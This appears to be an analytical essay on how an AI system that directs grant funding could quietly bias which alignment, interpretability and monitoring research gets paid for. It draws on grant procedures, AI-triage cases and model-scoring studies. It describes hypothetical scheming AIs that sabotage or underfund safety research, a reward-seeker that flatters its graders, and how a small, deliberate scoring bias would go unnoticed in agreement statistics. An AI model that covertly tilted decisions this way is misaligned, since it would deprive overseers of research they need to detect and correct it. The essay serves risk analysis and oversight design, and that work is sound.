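# How an AI-directed funder could tilt alignment and oversight research

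## What does it mean for an AI to direct safety research grants?

AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of the work outside AI companies depends on grants from a small number of funders. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of public figures and best guesses, lists Coefficient Giving as the largest, with about $400 million and 226 published grants in 2025, followed by Longview Philanthropy with $60 million. Whoever chooses the grants at a few such organisations strongly influences what the field studies.

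An AI-directed funder is a grant programme in which an AI system decides, formally or in practice, what to fund. Some funders already let AI systems screen or score applications, and some proposals for deals with misaligned AIs would give those AIs money to spend. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers and users intend. This mismatch can arise without anyone planning it. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, a 2025 call for proposals, warned that AI systems might "pursue goals that no one gave them". A hidden goal is one that an AI pursues without disclosing it.

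Tilt is a consistent preference in funding decisions for or against a kind of research, for reasons other than its merit. Suppose a programme often chooses between two proposals of about equal quality, and whenever one of them is about monitoring AI systems, it picks the other. Each decision is defensible on its own, but after a few hundred of them, the programme has funded very little monitoring research.

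Hypothetically, an AI could serve a hidden goal through many grants, each of which a careful reader would approve, but there is no known case of this.

### A grant round from call to renewal

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. The fund published its procedure in enough detail to follow a funding round from beginning to end.

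A grant round opens with a call for proposals, which sets out what the funder wants to pay for, who may apply and how much money there is. Researchers write their proposals to fit the call, so the call shapes the outcome before anyone applies. The Alignment Project made each applicant pick one of its priority areas. Open Philanthropy named 21 areas and said it would favour applications within them.

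The next step is triage, a first screening that rejects applications before full review. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants confirmed their eligibility and then sent an expression of interest with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. Open Philanthropy asked for 300 words in all and aimed to reply within two weeks.

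Scoring comes next, though in the UK round it began during triage. Reviewers judged each expression of interest on its relevance, feasibility and novelty, the practical use of its outputs, and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to write a full application with the help of a research sponsor, an expert the fund assigned to them. A panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the full applications. Each funder in the coalition behind the project could also score applications by its own criteria before the final choice.

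Most of the rejections came at the first stage, which was based on a short form. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came in, 101 reached the shortlist and 60 received funding. About 700 of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications were therefore rejected before the shortlist.

A funder can still influence research after awarding a grant. Successful applicants sign an agreement that fixes the terms, and the Alignment Project pays them monthly in arrears, provided they report on their milestones, the intermediate results they have promised. Because milestones define what counts as progress, they can steer a project towards one part of its subject. At the end the team files a final report. To continue, it usually has to seek a renewal, and the funder chooses again, knowing what the first grant produced. A funder can also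 decline to hold another round. UK AISI told prospective applicants on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

### Four degrees of delegation

An AI system can play a small part in this process or take it over. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades AI agents by the role they leave to the user, with "approver" and "observer" as the two most hands-off roles. AI involvement in grant-making can be graded on a similar scale, with four degrees.

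In the lightest form of AI involvement, the AI summarises a proposal, and a reviewer reads the summary, scores the proposal and decides. The European Research Council (ERC), a large public funder of basic science, forbids even this. Its rules, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), bar reviewers from reading an AI summary in place of the proposal, even when the model runs on their own computer and no data leaves it. The ERC reasons that a reviewer who relies on a summary is no longer judging the work as the applicant described it. The rules also bar reviewers from having an AI draft a review for them to edit, but still allow them to use AI to look up background on a topic or polish their prose.

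At the second degree, the AI screens applications. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a tool that estimated each application's chance of passing to the next round and sorted the pile into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review", leaving staff to decide only the last group. People still choose among the remaining applications, but they can't select any that the AI has rejected. That was the complaint about a cybersecurity call funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI rejected half the applications before anyone had read them. After the backlash, CRANE, the body behind the call, agreed to reassess every application, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

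In the third degree, the AI decides which applications to fund, subject to an official's approval. It scores and ranks them and draws up the list of awards. UKRI has projects that test parts of this arrangement, with AI as a reviewer and as a "meta-reviewer", according to the Research on Research Institute's page *AI in Funding*.

At the fourth degree, the AI spends its own money and makes grants without anyone's approval. People can only read a log of the grants it has made and, if they have kept the means to do so, switch it off.

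A programme of the fourth degree is an AI-directed funder by definition, and one that uses AI only for summaries will seldom be one. The two degrees in between are harder to classify. A screen that removes half the applications leaves people a real choice, but one that removes nine-tenths may leave them very little. Where a person signs off on the AI's decisions, the answer depends on what that person has the power to do and what they do in practice.

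### Why a signature may not be a decision

An official who receives a ranked list of sixty proposed awards, with a paragraph supporting each, can approve it with a signature. To change it, the official has to read lower-ranked proposals, find one that deserves to move up, and argue that it should replace one of the sixty. Reviewing the list can reveal a bad award, but it doesn't show which good proposals lost or whether they had anything in common. If all 101 proposals on the Alignment Project's shortlist had been good enough to fund, the official would have had no reason to object to any of the top sixty, whichever ones the ranker had chosen.

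Human grant-making gives some indication of how closely the person who approves grants follows a ranking. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), scientists score the applications, staff rank them and make recommendations, an advisory council comments, and the institute's director decides. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Selected NIH Institutes Met Requirements for Documenting Peer Review* (2021) examined a sample of 540 grants that six institutes had awarded in the 2018 fiscal year. The institutes had departed from the rank order for 109 of them. The neurological institute did so for 8 of its 184 sampled grants, and the institute for diabetes and kidney disease for 67 of its 130. Institutes must justify a departure in writing but don't have to justify following the order. For 37 of the 109 departures, the inspectors found little or no reasoning on file.

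So funding decisions at one institute matched the reviewers' ranking in all but a few cases (perhaps because the officials agreed with it), while officials at another plainly chose for themselves, even though both had the same formal power. About half of the NIH's institutes also used to set a payline, a cutoff score that an application normally had to meet to get money. NIH (2025) announced that the institutes would stop relying on paylines from January 2026 and weigh the full reviews instead. The directors would keep their authority to decide.

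An AI can give fluent reasons for its rankings, and those reasons may make people more likely to defer to it. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with a written explanation. Across 3,002 decisions, the explanations increased reliance on the AI rather than sharpening people's own judgment. They also appeared to lead evaluators to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential. The evaluators were judging innovations, not research proposals, but screening many entries quickly is similar to grant triage.

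Deferring to a model's ranking can be reasonable. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, warns that a model's score can anchor human reviewers and lead them to spend their effort confirming it. But it also cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which more frequent exceptions by managers were associated with worse hires on average. If a ranking is usually better than an official's own hunch, a sensible official will follow it, and the same habit would lead them to follow a tilted ranking too.

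European law has faced the same problem with credit scores. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. SCHUFA produces the score and a bank decides whether to lend. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the bank "draws strongly" on it, as the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* explains. It relied on the German court's account that, in practice, a poor score nearly always led the bank to refuse the loan (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The ruling is about personal data and does not govern research grants as such, but its test carries over well. We can tell who is choosing grants by checking how often the outcome differs from the score.

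### What the money pays for

Alignment research is work on giving AI systems the goals people intend. One Alignment Project grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are working on a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If the method works at scale, developers could better predict what kind of model a training run will produce.

Oversight research is work on checking and correcting AI systems, and it includes interpretability, evaluations, control and monitoring. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model by examining the numbers it computes on its way to an answer and trying to work out what they represent. Open Philanthropy offered to fund benchmarks for this work, meaning standard sets of tasks that a good interpretability method ought to solve, so that people could compare methods.

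An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. These can differ, since a model may be able to carry out a harmful task and still refuse. Open Philanthropy wanted, among other projects, a test of whether a model can hide dangerous abilities from its examiners, regardless of whether it ever does.

Control research aims to keep AI systems safe to use even if they are misaligned. In a typical study, one team builds safeguards around a model, and another tests them by having the model attempt sabotage. A longer guide to the call from Open Philanthropy suggests measuring how well human auditing works as a safeguard.

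Monitoring means watching a model's actions or written reasoning for signs of harm. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or a second model can read them. Open Philanthropy asked for research on when these steps carry meaning beyond their plain words, and on how to detect and prevent that.

Funders divide this research in different ways. UK AISI's Alignment Project starts from two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them (control), and how to design systems that do not attempt them (alignment). *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* then lists eleven areas, mostly by academic discipline. Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving 2025), sorted its 21 areas by the problem they address, grouping them into adversarial machine learning, sophisticated misbehaviour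 in language models, model transparency, trust from first principles, and alternative approaches.

| Kind of research | UK AISI, eleven areas | Open Philanthropy, 21 areas |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | One area | Most of the seven areas under model transparency |
| Evaluations | Benchmark design and evaluation; evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning | Several areas, including tests for hidden abilities; a separate call for capability evaluations |
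| Control | One area | One area, control evaluations |
| Monitoring | No area of its own; control includes the use of oversight models | Activation monitoring, under model transparency; encoded reasoning, under sophisticated misbehaviour |
| Theory | Information theory and cryptography; computational complexity; economic and game theory; probabilistic methods; learning theory | Two areas, under trust from first principles |
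| Other | Cognitive science; post-training and elicitation | New approaches to superintelligence; conceptual work on risk; others |

Both lists favour some research areas over others, and both funders say so. UK AISI deliberately chose areas that it thought the field underrates. Open Philanthropy admitted a bias towards subjects its own grant evaluators knew well. It starred its eight favourite areas, including control evaluations, and put a dagger on three for which it would set a high bar. One of those three, new approaches to aligning superintelligence, has no dagger in the longer guide, even though the mark meant a lower chance of funding.

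These are judgments about merit or about what a funder is competent to assess, and applicants can read and dispute them, so they aren't tilt in the sense defined above. But they make tilt hard to recognise, because an AI-directed funder with a hidden goal could give the same reasons as sincere funders. It could call one area underrated, or say that it lacks the expertise to judge another.

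## How much grant selection do AI systems do already, and how well?

A few research funders already use AI systems to reject applications at triage. No funder is publicly known to let an AI system choose a research programme's final awards.

### Triage at CRANE and La Caixa

The furthest-reaching case is CRANE's cybersecurity call, in which AI rejected half the applications. The University of Oxford leads CRANE, a research network with £6 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI, according to TechRound. The call was small, with about £580,000 available in awards of up to £50,000 each, and CRANE planned to tell applicants the outcome six weeks after the deadline (CRANE, 2026).

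In its call document, CRANE told applicants that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals", but not that an AI tool could reject them by itself. It promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that an award panel would make the final ranking decisions. Those promises gave little protection to the rejected half, which had no reviewers.

The call was also closer to AI safety than its title suggests. Its topics included how to keep AI systems transparent and under oversight, how to keep meaningful human control when people work alongside them, and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. Some of this is oversight research, though not labeled as such, so an AI system was helping to decide which oversight proposals people would see. We don't know whether it rejected them more often than the others. CRANE said it would keep a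 record of its decisions until March 2030, so an auditor could still check.

In early December 2026, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed and did not mention the triage or the reassessment CRANE had promised, although the winning projects were due to start between October and December.

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona also uses AI for triage, in a scheme that Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) presented as a pilot in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. According to Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, language models score the proposals and two experts briefly review the lowest-scoring ones. The foundation rejects a proposal only if both experts also judge it weak. Three experts fully review the rest.

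In the 2025 round, according to the news report *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the algorithms flagged 122 of 714 applications as unlikely to succeed. Human reviewers kept 46 of these in the competition, more than a third, and the foundation rejected the other 76. Each rejected application would have needed three full reviews, so the screening saved 228 full reviews but required 244 quick ones.

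The rescues show how much the human check matters, but not what the algorithms may have missed among the 592 applications they passed. Those applications did at least receive a full review. The foundation trained its model on applications that had succeeded in earlier years, so the model probably favours proposals that resemble past winners. That could unintentionally put an unfamiliar line of research at a disadvantage.

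### A national funder under pressure

UKRI is moving more cautiously than the network it supports. On 10 September 2026, about two weeks before the CRANE story became public, UKRI announced eight changes to how it assesses applications. One was to explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with a trial that doesn't affect live applications. The UK Metascience Unit, a government unit that studies how research funding works, will help compare an AI's assessments of past applications with the decisions people made.

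Several of the other measures rely on people. UKRI will test an initial triage by staff, including outright rejections, and more schemes will use distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. Salmon (2026) notes in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* that UKRI also committed to keeping human judgment central to funding decisions.

Funders still face strong pressure to automate. UKRI wants to at least halve its processing times by 2031, with a target of 90 days for bids that researchers initiate, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). Over seven years, its applications rose by more than 80% while the number of grants halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. These figures imply that an average applicant's chance of success fell to just over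 a quarter of what it was.

Other funders are seeing similar growth. Applications across 12 funders rose 57% between the launch of ChatGPT and late 2025, according to the Research on Research Institute's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*. The institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports increases ranging from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The researchers behind the figures think AI writing tools explain a significant part of the growth, though not necessarily all of it.

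Reviewers are hard to find. Academics turn down about nine in ten of UKRI's requests for reviews, according to a personal communication that Sandström and Thelwall cite. AI makes applications easier to write but doesn't make experts more willing to read them, and AI triage is an obvious way to make up for the shortage of reviewers.

### Why AI safety funders may follow

Another reason for AI safety funders to automate is that their budgets are growing faster than their staff can comfortably handle. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026 with three staff, or about $83 million per person. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has one person for $40 million. Coefficient Giving is better staffed, with an estimated 75 people for $1 billion, or about $13 million each. These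 counts exclude part-time evaluators, on whom some funders rely heavily.

Another $40 billion a year may follow the stock-market listings of two AI companies, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since gone public. But Chen also asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, because much of the money for safety research depends on them. A funder unsure that its income will last may hesitate to hire permanent staff, and software is easier to scale up and down than a staff.

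Speed matters to these funders as well. Lightcone Commons, a new platform for joint grant rounds, hopes to run one every month.

Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, automatically filters out submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or that appear to be AI-generated, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Removing spam and off-topic entries is sensible, but it requires deciding what counts as work on catastrophic AI risk, which can be contestable for unusual research.

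grantmaking.ai is a public database of AI safety projects that need money, with reviews by people who know the field. When its founders announced it in April 2026, they hoped that AI systems would soon triage applications and match projects to funders' priorities. They thought the main obstacle was a lack of organised data, not the models' ability. They also launched a $1 million round of small grants and promised to publish every application, review and decision. Manifund, the platform that handles the money, has listed $239,650 in pending grants from grantmaking.ai's account, including $10,000 for an interpretability project.

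AI advice can also reach funders informally. Chen wrote a list of questions for a strategy summit in October 2026 and collected comments from about five people. One reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, had put the chance of a crash in AI company valuations at 10%, and added that their own guess would have been higher, if anything. Another thought funders could simply ask AI systems for the odds, because the systems were now superhuman at forecasting. Nothing suggests that the estimate was biased, but the question was partly about the prospects of the company that made Claude. If a funder plans its spending around such forecasts, AI systems influence its grants before any application arrives.

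Outside research funding, an experiment called zooidfund already lets AI agents find humanitarian campaigns, assess them and donate to them directly. This is the fourth degree of delegation described in the previous section.

### How closely models agree with reviewers

The best evidence on how well AI systems score research proposals comes from Britain. The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes a UKRI-funded project to test AI in four roles: triage, third reviewer, "meta-reviewer" (which combines other people's reviews) and specialist agents that each score one criterion. The project's two leaders also helped write the largest accuracy study so far.

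For that study, *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) obtained 2,267 applications from four UKRI calls in 2023. Two calls were in the social sciences and two in engineering and the physical sciences, and all were open to any topic within their field. The researchers ran six open-weight models, which anyone can download, inside a secure UKRI system with no internet access. They gave the models the funders' assessment criteria, had each main model score every proposal ten times with slightly different wording, and averaged the results.

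The models gave higher scores than people did, and their scores were close together, so the researchers compared rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two scorers put the proposals in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized model from Google, did best overall.

| Who is compared with whom | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| One reviewer with another | 0.24 |
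| Gemma 3 27B with one reviewer | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B with the reviewers' average | 0.26 |
| One panellist with another | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B with one panellist | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 27B with the panellists' average | 0.17 |

The model agreed with a typical reviewer slightly less than another reviewer did. That is a low standard, because reviewers barely agree among themselves. The panellists, who compare many applications and help choose the winners, agreed with each other much more than the reviewers did, and far more than the model agreed with them. Part of that second gap arises because panellists see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which brings their judgments closer together, whereas the model worked alone.

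The model also had less information than the people did. It read only the sections on the project's vision and approach, not the budget or the description of the team. The researchers therefore think their figures probably understate what it could do.

Thelwall and colleagues also express the result as the chance of picking the better of two proposals. If the reviewers' average is right, someone using the model's scores would pick correctly 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

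The following rough estimates assume that scores follow a bell curve and that the reviewers' average is correct. A tool as accurate as Gemma 3 27B that rejected half of all applications, as CRANE's did, would reject nearly a third of the proposals that reviewers placed in the top tenth. If it flagged only the lowest 17%, as La Caixa's does, it would flag about 7% of those top proposals, and two people could then overrule it. CRANE's tool may have been better or worse than Gemma. Even so, the share of applications a tool screens out and whether people check its decisions matter at least as much as the choice of model.

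Thelwall and colleagues conclude that the scores are too weak to replace experts on the final panel but could help find the weakest proposals, replace one reviewer or provide a second opinion. They also say AI might occasionally decide alone, for instance on emergency funding or on grants too small to justify the experts' time. CRANE's awards, at £50,000 or less, might be small enough to qualify.

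An older set of applications gives similar results. Sandström and Thelwall had six models score 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. On average, the models' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.22. Gemma 3 27B again did best, at 0.33, when given only titles and summaries. Adding the full text brought no clear improvement, and the researchers call the scores pattern-based guesses rather than evaluations in any meaningful sense. Expert panels agreed with each other far more, with a correlation of 0.62, but only 26 proposals had been scored by two panels.

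Models can do better on a narrow task. Thelwall and colleagues cite earlier work on requests to use a physics facility, in which correlations with expert scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the year and the tool.

All the models in the UK and Swedish studies are much less capable than today's best models. The researchers chose models small enough to run offline because the proposals were confidential, and settled on Gemma 3 27B for the UK study in 2025. Today's best models may well agree with experts more closely, although the evidence from these studies is mixed. The smallest version of Gemma did much worse than the largest, Gemma 3 27B, but two slightly bigger models that reason step by step before answering also did worse than Gemma 3 27B.

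### Why agreement can't rule out a tilt

Both studies measure how closely a model's ranking matches that of human experts, but not whether the mismatches are biased, for example against a particular subject or kind of applicant.

In 1997, Wennerås and Wold used the Swedish fellowship applications to show that women had to be substantially more productive than men to receive comparable scores. A model that matched those experts perfectly would have reproduced their bias, and a study measuring accuracy against the experts' scores would have rated it perfectly accurate.

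A model's own bias could also go unnoticed, because a correlation averages over every proposal. In the first of the engineering calls, Gemma's scores were much less spread out than the reviewers', with a standard deviation of 0.29 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.82. Suppose that a tenth of the proposals in such a call are about monitoring AI systems, and that the model marks each of them down by 0.15 points even though they are as good as the rest. If the funder then funds the top tenth by score, about 4% of the monitoring proposals will succeed, compared with nearly 11% of the others. Yet the correlation with the reviewers' average would fall only from 0.263 to about 0.260, a change far smaller than the study's statistical uncertainty.

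Using several models might not help, because their scores may be skewed in the same direction. In the Swedish study, Sandström and Thelwall found an average correlation of 0.34 between models. If the models had agreed with one another only because each partly matched the experts, that correlation would have been about 0.05 (0.22 × 0.22), or slightly more after allowing for noise in the experts' scores. Something that did not affect the experts' scores evidently influenced several models' scores in the same way. It could be as harmless as higher scores for a certain style of writing, but averaging the models' scores would preserve it.

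Thelwall and colleagues raise the related concern that a commercial model's slanted training data, or its developer's political priorities, could influence which research on sensitive topics gets funded. They advise funders to monitor for such biases. UKRI's retrospective trial could begin to do that if it breaks down the disagreements between AI and people by subject, since a single figure for overall agreement wouldn't show whether the AI favours or disfavours particular topics.

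## Why would a misaligned AI care which safety research is paid for?

A misaligned AI could have a reason to tilt grants if some safety research might reveal its goals or lead developers to change them. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* illustrates this motive with a fictional AI company in March 2028. The company's model, CoCo-Q, is misaligned but too weak to seize power, so it does most of its work as asked. It occasionally and quietly sabotages research to stop people from developing anything that could uncover its misalignment or change its goals. The sabotage works best in interpretability and alignment, where results are hard to check. An AI-directed funder with the same aim could pay for other research instead.

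A schemer is an AI that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. Words like "want" and "fear" are shorthand here. Arguments of this kind only require that an AI act as if it had such states, as the law professor Peter Salib points out in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024).

### Five premises

The argument for a motive needs five premises, the first of which is that the AI has goals beyond its immediate task. A model that cares about nothing after it has scored a proposal gains nothing from tilting the funding. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that AIs need long-term goals even to do alignment research. The field aims at a distant result, but each AI in it can work on a limited task with a near-term target. Scoring proposals against a list of criteria fits that description well, and running a programme for several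 years less so, because it involves long-term planning.

The AI must also stand to lose from some of the research because it would expose or correct either the AI itself or later models. Research funded this year may take two or three years to produce a usable method, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model that chose the grants. CoCo-Q's successor, for example, arrives after nine months. Tilting the grants would therefore mostly protect later models, which is useful only to an AI that cares what happens to them or expects to stay in use for a long time.

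The AI also has to recognise the threatening research, and even experts disagree about which alignment research is any good. Carlsmith has met people who think conceptual work, which nobody can yet test by experiment, is basically the only kind that matters, and others who think it is basically irrelevant. Suppose that half of the borderline proposals threaten the AI and that it classifies proposals correctly 60% of the time. Of every ten it rejects as threats, six would be real ones, only one more than if it had rejected ten at random. A more capable AI would do better, and a small advantage could add up over many funding rounds.

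Even a well-aimed tilt in funding helps the AI only if it changes what researchers do. Applicants rejected by one funder can try another, and AI companies fund safety research themselves, so a small programme might change who gets its money without changing what the field studies. These alternatives offer less protection where a few funders hold most of the money, as in AI safety, or where several funders rely on the same model, because copies of a model can lean the same way without communicating.

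Finally, a tilt must be harder to catch than open resistance. A model that refuses an instruction or tampers with an experiment can give itself away in a single act, and Anthropic considers covert sabotage plausible enough to test for it in a fictional alignment project. A tilt consists of ordinary decisions, each with a stated reason. But it also leaves a record of hundreds of decisions for an auditor to count, and choosing grants honestly is always safer still for the AI.

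A misaligned AI would tilt research funding only if the gain were worth the risk, and how much risk it would accept depends heavily on its attitude to gambling. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, considers how much people would have to pay a misaligned AI to do a safety task that would cut its chance of taking over the universe from 50% to 49%. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, it would need almost 2% of the universe. The payment matters only if the takeover fails, so as a share *x* of the universe it must satisfy 0.49 + 0.51*x* > 0.50. If the AI is strongly risk-averse, meaning that each extra dollar is worth much less to it than the last, $1.99 is enough.

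The same figures indicate how much the AI would give up to prevent such research. The first AI would accept a considerable risk of discovery, and the second would make little effort. A weak AI like CoCo-Q has less to protect in either case because its own chance of a takeover is tiny.

### Which misaligned AIs would produce a tilt

A long-term schemer fits the premises best. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast written as a story, describes one called Agent-4. Roughly, it wants to keep doing AI research, keep growing in knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. It knows that its developer wants something else, and it is willing to scheme. If Agent-4 awarded grants, it would have a reason to withhold money from work that might get it shut down.

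Its predecessor, Agent-3, is misaligned but not hostile. It is honest only about matters that could be checked during training, and otherwise tends to tell people what they want to hear. The company comes to rely on its advice, including on allocating resources, because its short-term decisions turn out well. Its flattery makes it less useful when the effects of a decision are hard to judge, as with most research grants. Agent-3 would probably give a funder a polished version of their existing preferences.

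A reward-seeker is an AI that mainly wants high marks from whoever grades it. If the programme's staff grade its grant choices, it will pick what the staff like. It has little other reason to care which research gets funded, because it isn't trying to protect later models and the research will usually produce results long after the grades are in. It might still be less willing to fund work that could soon expose how it earns its marks. It might also try to please someone other than the staff if it expected that person to control its rewards later.

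Some AIs may not have one set of goals. Redwood Research considers fragmented AIs that scheme in some contexts and chase short-term reward in others. Such an AI might score monitoring proposals low in one batch and favour them in the next, and over a few hundred decisions much of the effect would cancel out. But a grant programme is a fairly uniform context, with the same form, criteria and instructions each time, so an AI that is inconsistent across all its work could be quite consistent within one programme.

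### An early AI's fear of later ones

The main argument against an early misaligned AI having a motive to undermine safety research is that later AIs may threaten it as much as people do. If so, it should want some of that research to succeed.

Salib's version begins with an AI that could build a more capable successor. Suppose developers trained the AI to make paperclips, and it trains the successor on the same target. Training can instil a goal that only correlated with the target during training, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for opening chests, which required keys. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Similarly, the first AI might end up valuing bent metal while its successor values cast metal, so each would consider the other's use of steel a waste.

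An AI can't ensure that its successor shares its goals just by copying them across. Its learned goals are spread over billions of parameters, and it would have to interpret them fully before it could make a successor pursue them. If a goal refers to the AI itself, for example, that *it* should bend as much metal as possible, even an exact copy would compete with it. Salib expects AIs to recognise this danger before they can solve it, and therefore to prefer that nobody builds more capable AIs until someone has solved alignment. Carlsmith makes the related point that AIs that escaped human control would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for themselves.

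Redwood Research considers three ways a successor might still serve an early AI's goals. The successor might happen to share them, it might repay the early AI for its help, or the early AI might secretly influence its training. Redwood doubts that an early AI could count on any of these. Shared goals are the most important exception for grant-making. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* acknowledges that an AI might help build its successors if it saw them as a good proxy for its goals and values. An AI with that belief would protect its own goals by protecting later models from safety research, so it would again have a reason to care which safety research is paid for.

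Salib also has to argue that AIs could cooperate to resist improvement, since competition might otherwise force it on them. An AI's case for supporting safety research doesn't depend on such cooperation. If more capable AIs are coming anyway, an early AI that fears them has even more reason to want people to control them.

But fear of later AIs gives the early AI a motive only if it also expects something better from people. If people stay in control and give it nothing, its goals fare as badly as they would under a hostile successor. Redwood thinks it could expect better from people, because they already exist and can negotiate with it openly, while a future AI can't.

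Putting these considerations together, the AI should want a research project to go ahead if

Δp × (H − L) > Δe × C

Here Δp is how much the project lowers the chance that a later AI takes over. H and L measure how well the early AI's goals are met under human control and under the later AI, respectively. Δe is how much the project raises the chance that people expose or retrain the early AI, and C is how much the early AI would lose if they did.

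Take a scale on which 100 is everything the AI wants, and let H be 6, L be 1 and C be 5. A project that lowers the chance of a later takeover by one percentage point is worth 0.05 to the AI. If the project also raises the chance of exposure by two points, the AI expects to lose 0.10 from that and would rather not fund it. If the results come too late for exposure to matter to the AI, that loss disappears and it should fund the project.

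On these assumptions, an early AI that expected something from people would divide safety research roughly as follows.

| Research | Effect on later AIs | Danger to the AI choosing grants | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what more capable models can access | Makes a takeover harder | Low, if the limits apply only to newer models | Favour |
| Theory of how training produces goals | Helps people, and perhaps the AI, to shape successors | Low at first, since theory takes time to apply | Favour |
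| Ways for people to make credible promises to AIs | None directly, but makes human control more attractive to the AI | Low | Favour |
| Tools for reading the goals of models now in use | Could help to control successors too | High | Avoid, unless results will come late |
| Tests for hidden goals in present models | Gives people a warning about successors | High, and soon | Avoid |

The AI would need interpretability research to secure a successor, but the same research could expose the AI. The counter-argument therefore weakens the AI's motive to tilt funding against safety research in general. The AI would still have a motive to disfavor research that could soon be used on it, and might do so while sincerely funding a great deal of useful safety work.

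### Deals that would give an AI money

An AI could make grants without working for a funder. Redwood Research proposes paying early scheming AIs to cooperate, for example by demonstrating their misalignment or by no longer sabotaging safety research. Since an AI can't own property, the developer would donate money to a foundation, earmarked for that AI's interests. Trustees would represent the AI, which could spend part of the money once people had at least partly confirmed that it was cooperating as agreed. Most of the money would probably stay invested until people could judge the AI's conduct properly. The AI could spend its share on anything harmless, and Redwood's examples include donating to its favourite cause.

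Another proposal would let an AI that gave convincing evidence of its misalignment spend $1 billion however it liked, as long as the spending didn't raise the risk of an AI takeover. Payments like this vary in how freely the AI can spend them and how much long-term influence they bring. A budget for research grants offers a lot of both. Computing time for private use may offer plenty of freedom but little influence, while an investment that the AI can't touch for decades may offer a lot of influence but little freedom.

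Research grants are a hard test of the condition on takeover risk. The $1 billion would be two and a half times what Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, gave in 2025. Suppose the AI spends it all on AI safety, and people vet each grant by asking whether it makes a takeover more likely. The answer will nearly always be no for a sound safety project, so the vetters could approve every grant without noticing a tilt in which research gets funded.

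The condition also doesn't specify what to compare the spending with. A billion dollars of good but lopsided safety research probably lowers the risk compared with no spending, but it may do so much less than an even-handed programme would. It could even raise the risk if it drew scarce researchers away from the work that most threatened the AI, or persuaded other funders that safety research had enough money. The AI's spending would be much easier to vet if it went to something unrelated to safety, such as paintings.

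An AI that earned its money by proving its misalignment couldn't pose as a neutral funder, but one that earned wages could, because it wouldn't have to confess to anything. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests paying every running copy of a model, and calculates that about 10 cents a day could be enough to keep a strongly risk-averse AI cooperative. It argues that this is safe partly because such small sums would hardly help an AI take over.

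But copies with a common goal could pool their wages. *AI 2027* imagines 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running at once. At the minimum of 10 cents a day each, they would earn about $11 million a year, enough to start a modest grant programme. *Risk-Averse AIs* advises paying tens, hundreds or thousands of times the minimum, to leave a margin for error. At a hundred times the minimum, the copies would earn $1.1 billion a year. The paper accepts that money motivates an AI best when the AI can spend it flexibly, but that too much flexibility is dangerous, so it recommends vetting what AIs ask for.

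### Tilt without intent

An AI-directed funder could also mislead a field without having a hidden goal. Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, all at UK AISI, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI-run alignment research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if none of the AIs involved is scheming.

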